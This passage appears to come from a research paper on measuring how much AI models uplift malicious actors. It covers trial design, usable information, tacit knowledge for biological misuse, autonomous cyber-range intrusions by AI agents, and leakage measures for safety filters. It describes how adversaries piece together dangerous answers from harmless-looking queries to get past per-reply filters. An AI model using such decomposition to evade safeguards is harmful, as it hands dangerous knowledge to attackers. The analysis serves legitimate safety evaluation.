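In a trial, real people choose the actions. Alvim and colleagues show that posterior vulnerability is a maximum over *strategies*, where a strategy specifies what to do after each output. A trial replaces this maximum with whatever its participants actually do. The treatment arm's mean score estimates

Σ π(x) P(b, y | x) S(w | b, y) s(w, x)

where the sum covers all values of x, b, y and w. S(w | b, y) is the share of participants who take action w after seeing b and y, and s(w, x) is the score for that action. The control arm's mean has the same form without y. For the difference between the two means to equal payoff uplift, the score has to match the adversary's gain, the participants have to use what they learn as well as the adversary would, and the analysis has to include the choice of whether to attempt the task at all.

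The sum also averages over possible secrets, but a trial with a single task has only one. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

A score matches the gain if the two differ only in units or by an added constant. Scores that give partial credit usually don't match. Suppose graders gave the thieves with five switches a fifth of a point for each correct one. The control arm would average 0.8, because it knows three positions and on average guesses one of the other two. The model that reveals switches 1 to 4 would raise the average to 0.9, and the model that reveals switches 2 to 5 would raise it to 1. These improvements of 0.1 and 0.2 understate the payoff uplifts, which are 0.25 and 0.75.

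Researchers also need to reward participants by the same rule they later use to evaluate them because, according to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), the scoring rule determines which beliefs make an action the best one. For example, a thief who fears the alarm has a reason not to guess, but a participant paid a flat fee does not. The paper allows an exception if researchers ask for beliefs instead of decisions and reward the answers with a *proper scoring rule*, under which nobody can expect to do better by misreporting a belief. The logarithmic gain function behind Shannon's measure is one such rule. Researchers could ask participants how likely their plans are to work, reward the answers with a proper scoring rule, and then calculate what an adversary with those beliefs and a given gain function would do.

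It is harder to make participants use information as an adversary would. Studies of malicious actors must rely on stand-ins, such as students and professionals, whose motives differ from real attackers' motives. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that proper incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on how well participants do. Participants' skill with AI also varies. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

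Some participants who are given the model won't use it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends comparing everyone assigned to the model with everyone assigned to the control arm, and separately estimating the effect on people who use the model when they have it. Suppose 60% of the treatment arm uses the model, nobody in the control arm does, and using it adds 0.5 to a person's expected score. The main comparison then gives 0.3, and the estimate for users gives 0.5. The estimate for users is probably closer to the payoff uplift of a determined adversary, who would almost certainly use the model.

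Poor use of information can bias the result in either direction. If we write each arm's mean score as the best achievable score minus a shortfall, then

difference in scores = payoff uplift + shortfall without the model − shortfall with the model

For example, someone who overlooks the right page of the manual may still ask a chatbot that has memorized the manual. This person improves a lot, although a careful reader would gain nothing from the chatbot. If real attackers would overlook the page too, the careful reader is the wrong baseline, and B should contain only what people like them would find. Amin and colleagues subtract only one shortfall, a "behavioral penalty" for misusing the AI's output. This in effect assumes that people already make the best use of what they know.

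### Whether to try at all

In a trial, researchers ask everyone in both arms to attempt the task, but an adversary outside the trial can decline. *Principles and Guidelines* has a template for the claims a trial can support, with blanks for the population, the task, the type of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. A researcher could fill in every blank correctly without learning whether anyone would have attempted the task unasked.

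Suppose success is worth 1, failure costs c and not trying is worth 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). Below this threshold a rational adversary stays at home. Now suppose that access to a model raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 in one trial, and from 0.85 to 0.95 in another trial with an easier task:

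| Cost of failure | Threshold | Payoff uplift, 0.5 to 0.8 | Payoff uplift, 0.85 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The first model raises the success rate three times as much as the second. But if the loss from failure, c, is 9, the first model gives no payoff uplift, because a rational adversary would not try at a success rate of either 0.5 or 0.8. The second model moves the adversary from not trying to making an attempt with an expected payoff of 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.50. If c is only a third, the adversary tries at all four success rates. Payoff uplift is then the difference in success rates multiplied by 1 + c, so the first model gives more uplift than the second.

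The zero in the table is based on the assumption that people can't tell their good plans from their bad ones. Suppose two thirds of the people with the model get a plan that works with probability 0.95, the rest get one that works with probability 0.5, and everyone knows which kind they have. The average is still 0.8, but the two thirds with the better plan now make an attempt worth 0.50, so the payoff uplift is 0.33. Mean success rates can therefore leave out much of a model's value to people who can choose not to make an attempt, which is another reason to ask participants how confident they are.

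Some risk models estimate attempts separately from success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Its companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a higher probability that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a higher number of attacks. In the example above, a single gain function links the two, because the chance of success determines who tries.

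Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define uplift in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* as the expected damage with an AI assistant minus the expected damage without it. They hold fixed the number of attempts and the time attackers are willing to spend. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative.

It is not obvious how to hold the number of attempts fixed. Suppose 100 people want to open a box, half of them would lose 9 units of payoff by failing and the other half a third of a unit, and a model raises the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.95. Without the model, only the 50 who would lose less try, and 42.5 of them succeed on average. With the model, all 100 try and 95 succeed on average, an increase of 52.5. Fixing the number of attempts at 50 gives an increase of 5, and fixing it at 100 gives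 only 10, because the calculation then includes 85 successes without the model, half of which would not have happened.

These figures are counts of opened boxes, which can differ sharply from the thieves' payoffs. If a thief gains 1 by opening the box and loses 9 by failing, a chance of success of 0.89 is too low to justify trying. A model that raises the chance to 0.91 makes the attempt barely worthwhile, so the payoff uplift is only 0.1, but the probability that the thief opens the box rises from 0 to 0.91. Someone who cares about harm to the public should therefore use the attacker's gains to predict who will try, and then count the harm separately.

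### Attackers who do not calculate

A gain doesn't have to be money or anything sensible. If an attacker would welcome the publicity of a failed attack, c is negative, and the attacker will try whatever the odds. This answers part of the likely objection that terrorists and thieves don't multiply payoffs by probabilities.

The rest of the objection is that people misjudge their chances or act on impulse. The definition can accommodate this too, because it needs a ranking of outcomes and a rule that links what people have learned to what they do. Choosing the action with the highest expected gain is one such rule, and an analyst can replace it with another, just as a trial replaces the maximum with its participants' strategies. A ranking may be enough to predict what someone will do, but the analyst still needs numerical gains to measure the uplift.

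The ranking of the two results depends on the attacker's decision rule. A reckless attacker always tries, even though he loses 9 if the attack fails. Raising his chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 increases his expected payoff by 3, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 increases it by 1, which is the opposite order from the rational attacker's. Ordinary success rates therefore rank the two results correctly for people who will attack no matter what.

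Under some decision rules, information can hurt the person who receives it. Amin and colleagues study *correlation neglect*, which means treating an AI's recommendation as independent of one's own knowledge when both rest partly on the same evidence. In their model, people who make this mistake still benefit from the AI if the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With a large overlap, a person helped by the AI never does better than the better of the two would do alone. Amin and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists' diagnoses got worse in some circumstances when they saw an AI's predictions.

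The same mistake can make a harmless chatbot the cause of an attack. Suppose the thief with codes A, B and C again faces a penalty of 9 and listens to the adviser who is right 70% of the time. A chatbot that copies this adviser adds no information, and a thief who knows about the copying still walks away every time. A thief who mistakes the chatbot for an independent second opinion becomes more than 90% sure of the code whenever both name A or both name B, and enters it. The true probability that the code is right is 82% for A and 67% for B. This thief's expected payoff falls from 0 to about −1.06, but the chance that the box opens rises from 0 to 0.56.

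Guo and colleagues defend the rational benchmark because it is an upper bound: no strategy can get a higher expected payoff from the same information. This makes V(π, (B, C)) a cautious estimate of how well an attacker with the model could do. It isn't an upper bound on the improvement, which can be larger for someone who overlooked the manual, or on the harm, which was larger for the thief who trusted the copy.

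Some evidence suggests that the rational measure is informative about people who are not fully rational. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that participants improved more over their unaided performance when the AI model had more information that complemented their own. But the participants were crowdworkers making ordinary decisions, and people planning a crime may respond differently.

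## Help that is not information: computation, skill and labour

An adversary who makes perfect use of all available information poorly represents the people AI helps most, because someone who could work out everything that follows from published text would have little need for a chatbot.

### The public-knowledge objection

This leads to an objection to measuring uplift as payoff uplift:

1. Payoff uplift compares the best possible use of the baseline with the best possible use of the baseline and the model together. It therefore assumes an adversary who draws every inference that the information supports.
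2. Most of what a model outputs follows from public text, because developers train models largely on public text.
3. For an adversary with internet access, the baseline already includes that text.
4. Models plainly help people who have internet access.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a model gives such an adversary almost no payoff uplift. If premise 4 is also true, payoff uplift misses most of the help that models give.

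The calculation behind this is short. Suppose the model's output y depends only on the public text b and on random noise that has nothing to do with the secret. Then

P(b, y | x) = P(b | x) P(y | b)

The factor P(y | b) doesn't depend on the secret or the action, so it has no effect on which action is best, and it sums to 1 over all outputs y. The formula for V(π, (B, C)) therefore reduces to V(π, B), and the payoff uplift is zero.

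Premise 2 is only roughly true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says the training data included private datasets and text generated by other models, as well as public information from the internet. Private data can contain facts that nobody has published. But such facts don't explain why a chatbot can help a student with an exercise whose answer follows from the student's own textbook.

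Premise 3 is easier to attack, since the baseline should contain only what a given person would find. Limiting the baseline this way accounts for models that save people a search, but not for models that help someone who has found the right page but can't work out what follows from it.

For example, suppose a box has two buttons, and its manual prints the product of two fifty-digit primes. The left button opens the box if the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3, and the right button opens it if the smaller prime ends in 7 or 9. A perfect reasoner with the manual always presses the correct button. A thief who can't factor the number is right half the time, with or without the manual. If a chatbot factors the number with standard software, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 1, but the payoff uplift is zero because the manual already determined the answer. The premise to give up is therefore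 that the adversary draws every inference from the information available.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar case, in which someone has intercepted an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans by Shannon's measure, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

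Xu and colleagues' solution is to limit the rules that a person can use to make forecasts. A *predictive family* F is a set of such rules. Each rule f turns an observation y, or the absence of any observation (written ∅), into a probability for every possible secret. The person's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family achieves, using the same logarithmic score as Shannon's measure:

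H_F(X) = min over f in F of Σ_x π(x) [−log₂ f(∅)(x)]

H_F(X | Y) = min over f in F of Σ_x Σ_y π(x) C(x, y) [−log₂ f(y)(x)]

*Usable information* is the difference between the two:

I_F(Y → X) = H_F(X) − H_F(X | Y)

If F contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If F contains only straight-line predictions with a fixed spread, it is the variance of what is being predicted multiplied by R², the measure of fit in linear regression. In the two-button example, the manual contains one bit of information about the correct button, but the thief can't use any of it until the chatbot has factored the number.

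The same restriction works for payoffs. Let F now be the set of strategies that the adversary can actually carry out. The best expected gain from the baseline is then

V_F(π, B) = max over s in F of Σ_x Σ_b π(x) P(b | x) g(s(b), x)

and the payoff uplift for this adversary is V_F(π, (B, C)) − V_F(π, B). For the thief with the two buttons, it is 0.5. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the corresponding quantity in bits, which is the information in one variable that is usable beyond another.

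Usable information keeps several properties of ordinary leakage. Xu and colleagues prove that it is never negative, that an observation independent of the secret contains none, and that a larger family never forecasts worse than a smaller one. The proof that it is never negative requires a condition they call *optional ignorance*, which means that a person who can make a forecast after seeing an observation can also make that forecast without looking. This condition can fail for real people, such as a thief who can't help counting a copied opinion as independent evidence. Even when the condition holds, usable information is guaranteed to be non-negative only on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single observations, which is negative whenever the reader would have done better to ignore the observation.

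Processing can increase the information available to an adversary who could not do that processing themselves. Ordinary leakage theory assumes that adversaries can do any processing, so they never gain more from a processed version of an output than from the original. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message increases the information that a human reader can use, although it adds none by Shannon's measure. A model that only processes public text can therefore still give its users information they could not have extracted, which answers the public-knowledge objection.

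Mutual information is symmetric, so an output gives exactly as much information about a secret as the secret gives about the output. This symmetry also fails when computation is limited. Anyone who can multiply can get the product of two fifty-digit primes in a moment, but factoring that product by hand is hopeless, so most people learn almost nothing about the primes from it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, assume, as cryptographers generally do, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They prove that when a reasoner with limited time predicts such a function's input and output in turn, its total uncertainty depends on which it predicts first. They also show that if the reasoner's forecasts fit the easy direction, they can't obey Bayes' theorem. This is a problem for calculating a limited adversary's payoff from a prior and a channel,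 because the standard calculation uses Bayes' theorem. The analyst has to specify or observe what the adversary can do with each piece of information.

Uplift also stops rising or falling steadily with ability, and is greatest for a thief somewhere in the middle. A thief with factoring software gains nothing from the chatbot, and neither does one who can't understand its answer.

### Where the limits come from

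Limiting the reasoner also moves some of what people fail to infer out of the shortfall from the best achievable score and into the definition of uplift. By a perfect reasoner's standard, the two-button thief has a payoff uplift of zero and a shortfall of 0.5, which the chatbot removes. That 0.5 counts as payoff uplift when the standard is a limited reasoner.

How much it moves depends on the choice of F. If an analyst includes in F only what trial participants happened to do, there is never any shortfall, and payoff uplift is just the difference in scores. The analyst would then learn nothing from the definition about an attacker with more time or stronger motives than the participants. To avoid this, the analyst needs to base the limits of F on something else, such as the software available, the hours someone could spend, or the courses they have taken. A thief who has factoring software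 but forgets to use it should still count as having a shortfall.

One practical advantage of usable information over Shannon's measure is that researchers can estimate it from samples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The bound is looser for richer families, so estimating how much information a versatile reasoner can use takes more data. Xu and colleagues wrote for machine learning, where the family might be all neural networks of a given type, but nobody has a comparable description of what a biology graduate can infer.

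### New structure from old text

Finzi and colleagues study how a program can learn a great deal without being given any new facts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became stronger than any person. The rules and the training procedure are short, so the finished program contains hardly any information by the classical measures. Yet it takes megabytes to store, and human players learn from its games.

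To capture what such a program has learned, Finzi and colleagues look for the shortest description of a data source X by a program that runs within a time limit T. The description has two parts, the program P itself and the bits needed to specify the data once the program has made its predictions:

P* = the program within time T that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the best program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the source. It measures the patterns an observer with this much time can find. The second part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

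Computation alone can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fixed program that stretches a few random bits into many, and Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly all of the resulting bits look random to an observer with limited time. Such a generator creates apparent noise but almost no patterns, which other programs can create. In one experiment, the researchers trained language models to predict how simple rules would change a row of cells, each of which switches on or off depending on its neighbours. The models mastered one rule quickly and made no progress on another. They kept improving on a third as training went on, because it produced complicated patterns that took a lot of computation to learn.

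Training a language model on public text is a far larger computation of the same general kind. Developers run it once, and users can then benefit from patterns they could never have found by reading. So nearly everything in a model could come from public text, and much of it could still be new to the public.

However, epiplexity can't replace payoff uplift. Finzi and colleagues designed it to compare training data, and they note that it doesn't measure whether the patterns a model learns are relevant to a particular task. A model that had learned only chess openings could have learned a lot of structure and still be useless to a thief.

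### Practical skill

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people can't put into words well enough for someone else to use. The need for it has long reassured people who worry about biological weapons, because a chatbot can only supply words. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026) that this reassurance is mostly misplaced. They distinguish *weak* tacit knowledge, which an expert could write down but usually hasn't, from *somatic* knowledge, such as muscle memory, and *communal* knowledge, which a team holds collectively.

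They mainly argue that these skills differ greatly in how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic manual techniques, weeks to months to carry out a whole procedure reliably, and years to diagnose failures that no documentation covers. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier to novices. But they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which US universities teach to most of the roughly 130,000 people who earn biology degrees each year.

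The number of graduates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that ordinary people can learn these skills from teachers in equipped laboratories, with plenty of time and no need for secrecy. The time estimates are better evidence for the argument, but they rest on the combined experience, about 60 years, of the scientists who wrote the article.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan whose staff received samples and extensive written protocols from the Russian institute that had designed the product. They still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds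 that some knowledge belongs to a team or an organization, so no individual could pass it on.

She also objects that novices can't tell when an AI's instructions contain a serious error. In terms of usable information, the novice's family of strategies doesn't include one such as "follow the correct answers and ignore the wrong ones". A model that is right 90% of the time may therefore be much less useful to a novice than to an expert who recognizes most of the mistakes.

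The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies an industrial programme and stresses that a weapon requires many stages after the first. Jia and colleagues consider the easiest route for an individual. The Soviet staff also had written documents, which can't answer questions, whereas a chatbot can respond to a description or photograph of what went wrong. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that language models can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. This is plausible for weak tacit knowledge, which experts could have put into words, but less plausible for muscle memory.

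In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera emphasizes the physical side of laboratory biology, comparing it to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly. But Olvera doesn't think this barrier to acquiring skill is permanent. Automated laboratories already encode some of these skills for particular workflows, and even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Trials that have novices do physical laboratory work can test how much of the skill a chatbot supplies today.

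### Can a skill be a secret?

Weak tacit knowledge fits the formalism because it can be put into words. If an expert could say "wait until it turns cloudy", then when to stop waiting is a fact the adversary doesn't know, and a model that supplies it is a channel.

Muscle memory is harder to treat as information, because even if the secret is defined as the exact sequence of movements that works, a thief who learned it might still be unable to perform it. Suppose a safe has a stiff dial that a beginner turns accurately enough in only 3 attempts out of 10. If a clairvoyant tells a beginner the combination, the chance of opening the safe in one attempt is 0.3. No further facts about the safe will raise that chance, so the remaining 0.7 chance of failure is not due to missing information about the secret.

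A better way to represent skill is as noise between what a person intends and what they do. If k(w′ | w) is the probability of doing w′ when intending w, the expected gain from intending w is

Σ_w′ k(w′ | w) g(w′, x)

Practice changes k, and information about the combination changes the probabilities of x. The two effects multiply, so certainty about the combination is worth at most 0.3 to the beginner and up to 1 to a locksmith who turns the dial accurately every time. The same chatbot therefore gives the locksmith more uplift, even if both start with no idea of the combination.

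Given more time, an adversary can use information to gain some skills. Suppose the thief has a month before the attempt, and one practice routine raises accuracy to 0.8 while the others barely help. The action is now "practise with this routine, then try". The thief doesn't know which routine is best, and a chatbot can provide that information, but the practice itself is still labour. Whether a skill is a fixed limit or something a model can help with therefore depends partly on how long the adversary is prepared to wait. Jia and colleagues' estimates matter because a barrier that takes weeks to overcome will stop far fewer determined people than one that takes years.

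### Agents that do the work

A model that acts for its user can remove the need for skill. Suppose an AI agent works out the combination of an electronic safe and opens it over the internet without displaying the combination. No information about the combination leaks to the thief, but the safe is open. The model has added an action, "ask the agent to open the safe", to the thief's action set.

The definition of payoff uplift can cover this case if the action set is allowed to grow. Write V₀ for the best expected gain with the actions available without the model, and V₁ for the best expected gain with the larger set:

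total payoff uplift = V₁(π, (B, C)) − V₀(π, B)

This total is never negative, since the adversary can always ignore both the new information and the new actions. It can be split into an information part and an action part in more than one way.

Suppose a box has four equally likely codes and jams after one wrong try. A model can give a thief a hint that reveals whether the code is one of the first two or the last two. It can also operate a gadget that unjams the box. One version of the gadget works once, and a better version works any number of times.

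| Help from the model | Chance of success, gadget works once | Chance of success, gadget always works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hint only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gadget only | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The total payoff uplift is 0.75 in both columns. With the gadget that works once, the split is 0.25 for information and 0.50 for action if the hint is added first, and these values swap if the gadget is added first. The hint and this gadget are complements, so whichever is added second accounts for more of the uplift. With the better gadget, the information part is 0.25 if the hint is added first and zero if it is added second, because a thief who can try every code doesn't need a hint.

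A developer considering whether to block the hints but leave the gadget available should ask what the hint adds when the thief already has the gadget. It adds 0.50 with the gadget that works once and nothing with the better one. So as agents become more capable, filtering what they tell their users may achieve less and less. Averaging over the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, credits the hint with 0.375 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. That is a fair way to divide a bill, but it doesn't correspond to any choice that a developer faces.

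The split also depends on who counts as the adversary. The combination that the agent worked out is information gained if the thief and the agent count as one adversary, but part of an action if only the thief counts. Even the factoring chatbot could go in either category, since factoring a number is both a calculation that makes the manual usable and work done for the thief. The total is the same however one classifies the help, which is a good reason to report it first.

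### What agents can already do alone

The action part has grown most visibly in cybersecurity, because an agent can carry out an attack through the same computer it uses to communicate. Anthropic's internal categories follow a similar distinction. A model in the lower tier of cyber risk gives meaningful technical assistance but still depends on people to complete large operations. A model in the upper tier can conduct operations entirely on its own and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier in June 2026.

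The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such abilities on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. By June, no model had completed a similar range with some basic defences added, according to AISI's findings in the Anthropic system card. The best attempts reached step 21 of 23. A user who couldn't complete the last two steps themselves would gain little from an agent that stopped there.

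On December 1, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both of these OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

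| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reported that the speed of progress had surprised AISI.

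AISI's runs, in which no expert helped the agent, are better evidence about unaided agents than the tests OpenAI reported when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Experts led those tests, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), so it is hard to tell how much a user without their knowledge would have achieved.

Twelve successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 78%, and all the runs were on one simulated network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, especially since the median run took 15 hours.

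AISI's test had no control arm, but an untrained novice with a search engine would presumably have almost no chance of breaking into a well-defended network, so the agent's success rate is probably close to the increase in the novice's chance of success. Nearly all of that increase comes from what the agent does, since the novice doesn't need to understand any of it. A professional team might have succeeded without the model, in which case the uplift would mostly be saved time and money.

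AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and safeguards can greatly change the action set. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with filters that pass suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of attacks on browser software, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds for users whom the filters stop, but someone who stole the model or found a reliable way past the filters would have the larger action set.

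## Leakage measures already applied to language models

A filter that checks one reply at a time can miss an answer that someone pieces together from several harmless-looking replies. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring how much an adversary learns from a model, rather than checking whether any single reply is forbidden. Of the measures already in use, this one comes closest to payoff uplift for dangerous knowledge, because it compares the adversary's beliefs before and after consulting the model.

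### Impermissible information leakage

The adversary in their experiments is a small language model that has to answer multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It can put a few questions of its own to a larger model protected by safety filters. If p₀ is the probability it gives to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterwards, the *impermissible information leakage* is

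p₁ log(p₁/p₀)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. This kind of adversary has a practical advantage over a human one because researchers can read its beliefs directly from the probabilities it assigns to the answers.

The simpler measure log(p₁/p₀) is the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final belief, p₁, so that the second rise scores a hundred times as much as the first. They also reject comparing accuracy before and after, because accuracy doesn't measure changes in confidence. But the plain difference p₁ − p₀ would solve both problems, since it reflects changes in confidence and is a hundred times as large for the second rise.

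Glukhov and colleagues' measure, averaged over the model's possible replies, resembles mutual information, but it adds up changes in belief only over the answers they consider dangerous to know, rather than over every possible answer. An adversary becoming certain of a harmless answer would count as a failure under a limit on mutual information, even though it gives a developer no reason to worry.

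The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) used 744 questions that safety filters had flagged. On average, the small models gained more information from combining replies to harmless-looking questions than from trying to provoke a forbidden reply. In the 2024 version, one small model gained an average of 0.95 nats on the biology questions with the first approach and 0.43 with the second.

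These averages are hard to interpret. A belief that rises from 0.25 to about 0.81 scores 0.95, but one that rises from 0.01 to 0.99 scores 4.5. A few questions on which the small model started out confidently wrong can therefore dominate the mean. The baseline is also the small model without a search engine, so the results don't show what the larger model adds beyond what an internet search provides.

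### Comparing the measure with payoffs

Suppose one thief gains 1 if a code works and loses nothing if it fails. This thief will always try the code, and the expected payoff is the probability that it works. A second thief also gains 1 if the code works but loses 4 if it fails, so trying it is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to work.

| Belief before and after | Leakage in nats | Gain to the first thief | Gain to the second thief |
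|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The leakage measure is much higher for the rise from 0.1 to 0.5 than for the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The first thief values the two rises equally, and the second gains only from the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The scores for the two rises add up to 1.33, but the score for going from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step is 1.98. Each thief's gains from the two rises add up to the gain from the single step.

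The measure also scores misleading replies strangely. If belief in the correct answer falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the score is −0.17, but if it falls to zero, the score is zero, the same as if the belief had not changed.

Averaging over replies makes the scores of successive steps add up, provided that the adversary's beliefs average out to the prior. The averaged measure is then the change in the expected value of p ln p, which is a convex function of p. By the theorem of Alvim and colleagues, it therefore corresponds to some gain function, which is easy to find here. Let the adversary name a number q between 0 and 1, and receive 1 + ln q − q if the answer in question is correct and −q if it isn't. The expected gain is

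p(1 + ln q) − q

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p ln p. So the averaged measure is the payoff uplift of a forecaster rewarded by this rule.

The graph of p ln p bends most sharply where p is small, so the measure gives most weight to information given to people who are still far from confident. Suppose one leak moves a belief from 0.1 to 0.5 a fifth of the time and to 0 otherwise, while another moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The averaged measure gives them nearly the same score, 0.16 and 0.18. The thief who needs to be 80% sure gains nothing from the first leak and 0.25 from the second.

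Soares and colleagues offer a better way to score a single run. They separate the adversary's belief, which determines the action, from the *baseline distribution*, which determines how well the action turns out. The baseline distribution should reflect the best available knowledge of the secret, which in a multiple-choice test is the correct answer. An evaluator could work out which action the small model's beliefs would lead a given adversary to take and score that action against the truth. Suppose a model makes the second thief 95% sure of a wrong code, lowering the thief's belief in the right one from 0.5 to 0.05. The thief makes an attempt and loses 4, but the leakage score is only −0.12.

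### What a limit costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also study a defence that keeps the average leakage below a limit ε for every adversary and question considered. One simple method, described in their 2024 version, is to replace some replies with blanks at random. If the most revealing reply would leak 2 nats on average and the limit is 0.5 nats, the model can answer only a quarter of the time. Honest users then get a quarter of the benefit, if blanks are useless to them. If the same limit must cover ten questions, the model can answer about one time in forty.

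The published version proves a more general bound for any defence that respects the limit. It measures an honest user's benefit as the mutual information between the model's reply and the answer to the user's own question:

benefit ≤ ε + H(user's answer | adversary's answer) + harmless information

The middle term is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's answer if one knew the adversary's answer. The last term is the information the reply reveals about the harmless answers to the adversary's question. The proof starts from the fact that the user can't learn more than what the reply reveals about the adversary's question plus what it reveals about the user's question once the adversary's is settled. The first part consists of dangerous information, which the limit caps at ε, and harmless information, which is the last term. The second part can't exceed the remaining uncertainty,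 which is the middle term.

For example, an owner who has forgotten the code to a box needs exactly what a thief needs, so the middle term is zero. If every code counts as dangerous, the last term is also zero, and the owner can learn at most ε. For someone who wants to know how locks were made in the eighteenth century, the middle term is already as large as everything they could learn, so the bound doesn't imply that they lose anything. The theorem shows that a limit reduces what honest users can learn where their questions overlap with malicious ones, which is common in biology and computer security. It doesn't show how large the overlap is. The theorem also measures the benefit in bits, so it has the same weakness as the leakage measure.

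The rule for ten questions has a further problem, because replies can leak more together than the sum of what they leak separately. Glukhov and colleagues show that the total leakage is at most the sum of the separate limits plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. The owner's two coin tosses leak nothing separately, so this term accounts for the entire bit that they leak together. They say that the term is zero if each reply depends only on the answer the adversary is looking for. But replies to harmless-looking questions are mostly about other facts, from which the adversary works out the answer, so the term is likely to matter in the situation that motivated their paper.

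### Bits disclosed per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate the mutual information between what an attacker can observe in one reply and a target, such as whether an attempt to get past a model's refusals succeeds. They argue that if each reply carries I bits about the target, an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries.

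This formula is wrong as a strict minimum on the number of queries. If a reply always revealed a yes-or-no secret, it would carry one bit and one query would be enough, but the formula gives ten for a failure rate of one in a thousand. It is more plausible as a rule of thumb for weak leaks, where doubling the information per reply roughly halves the number of queries.

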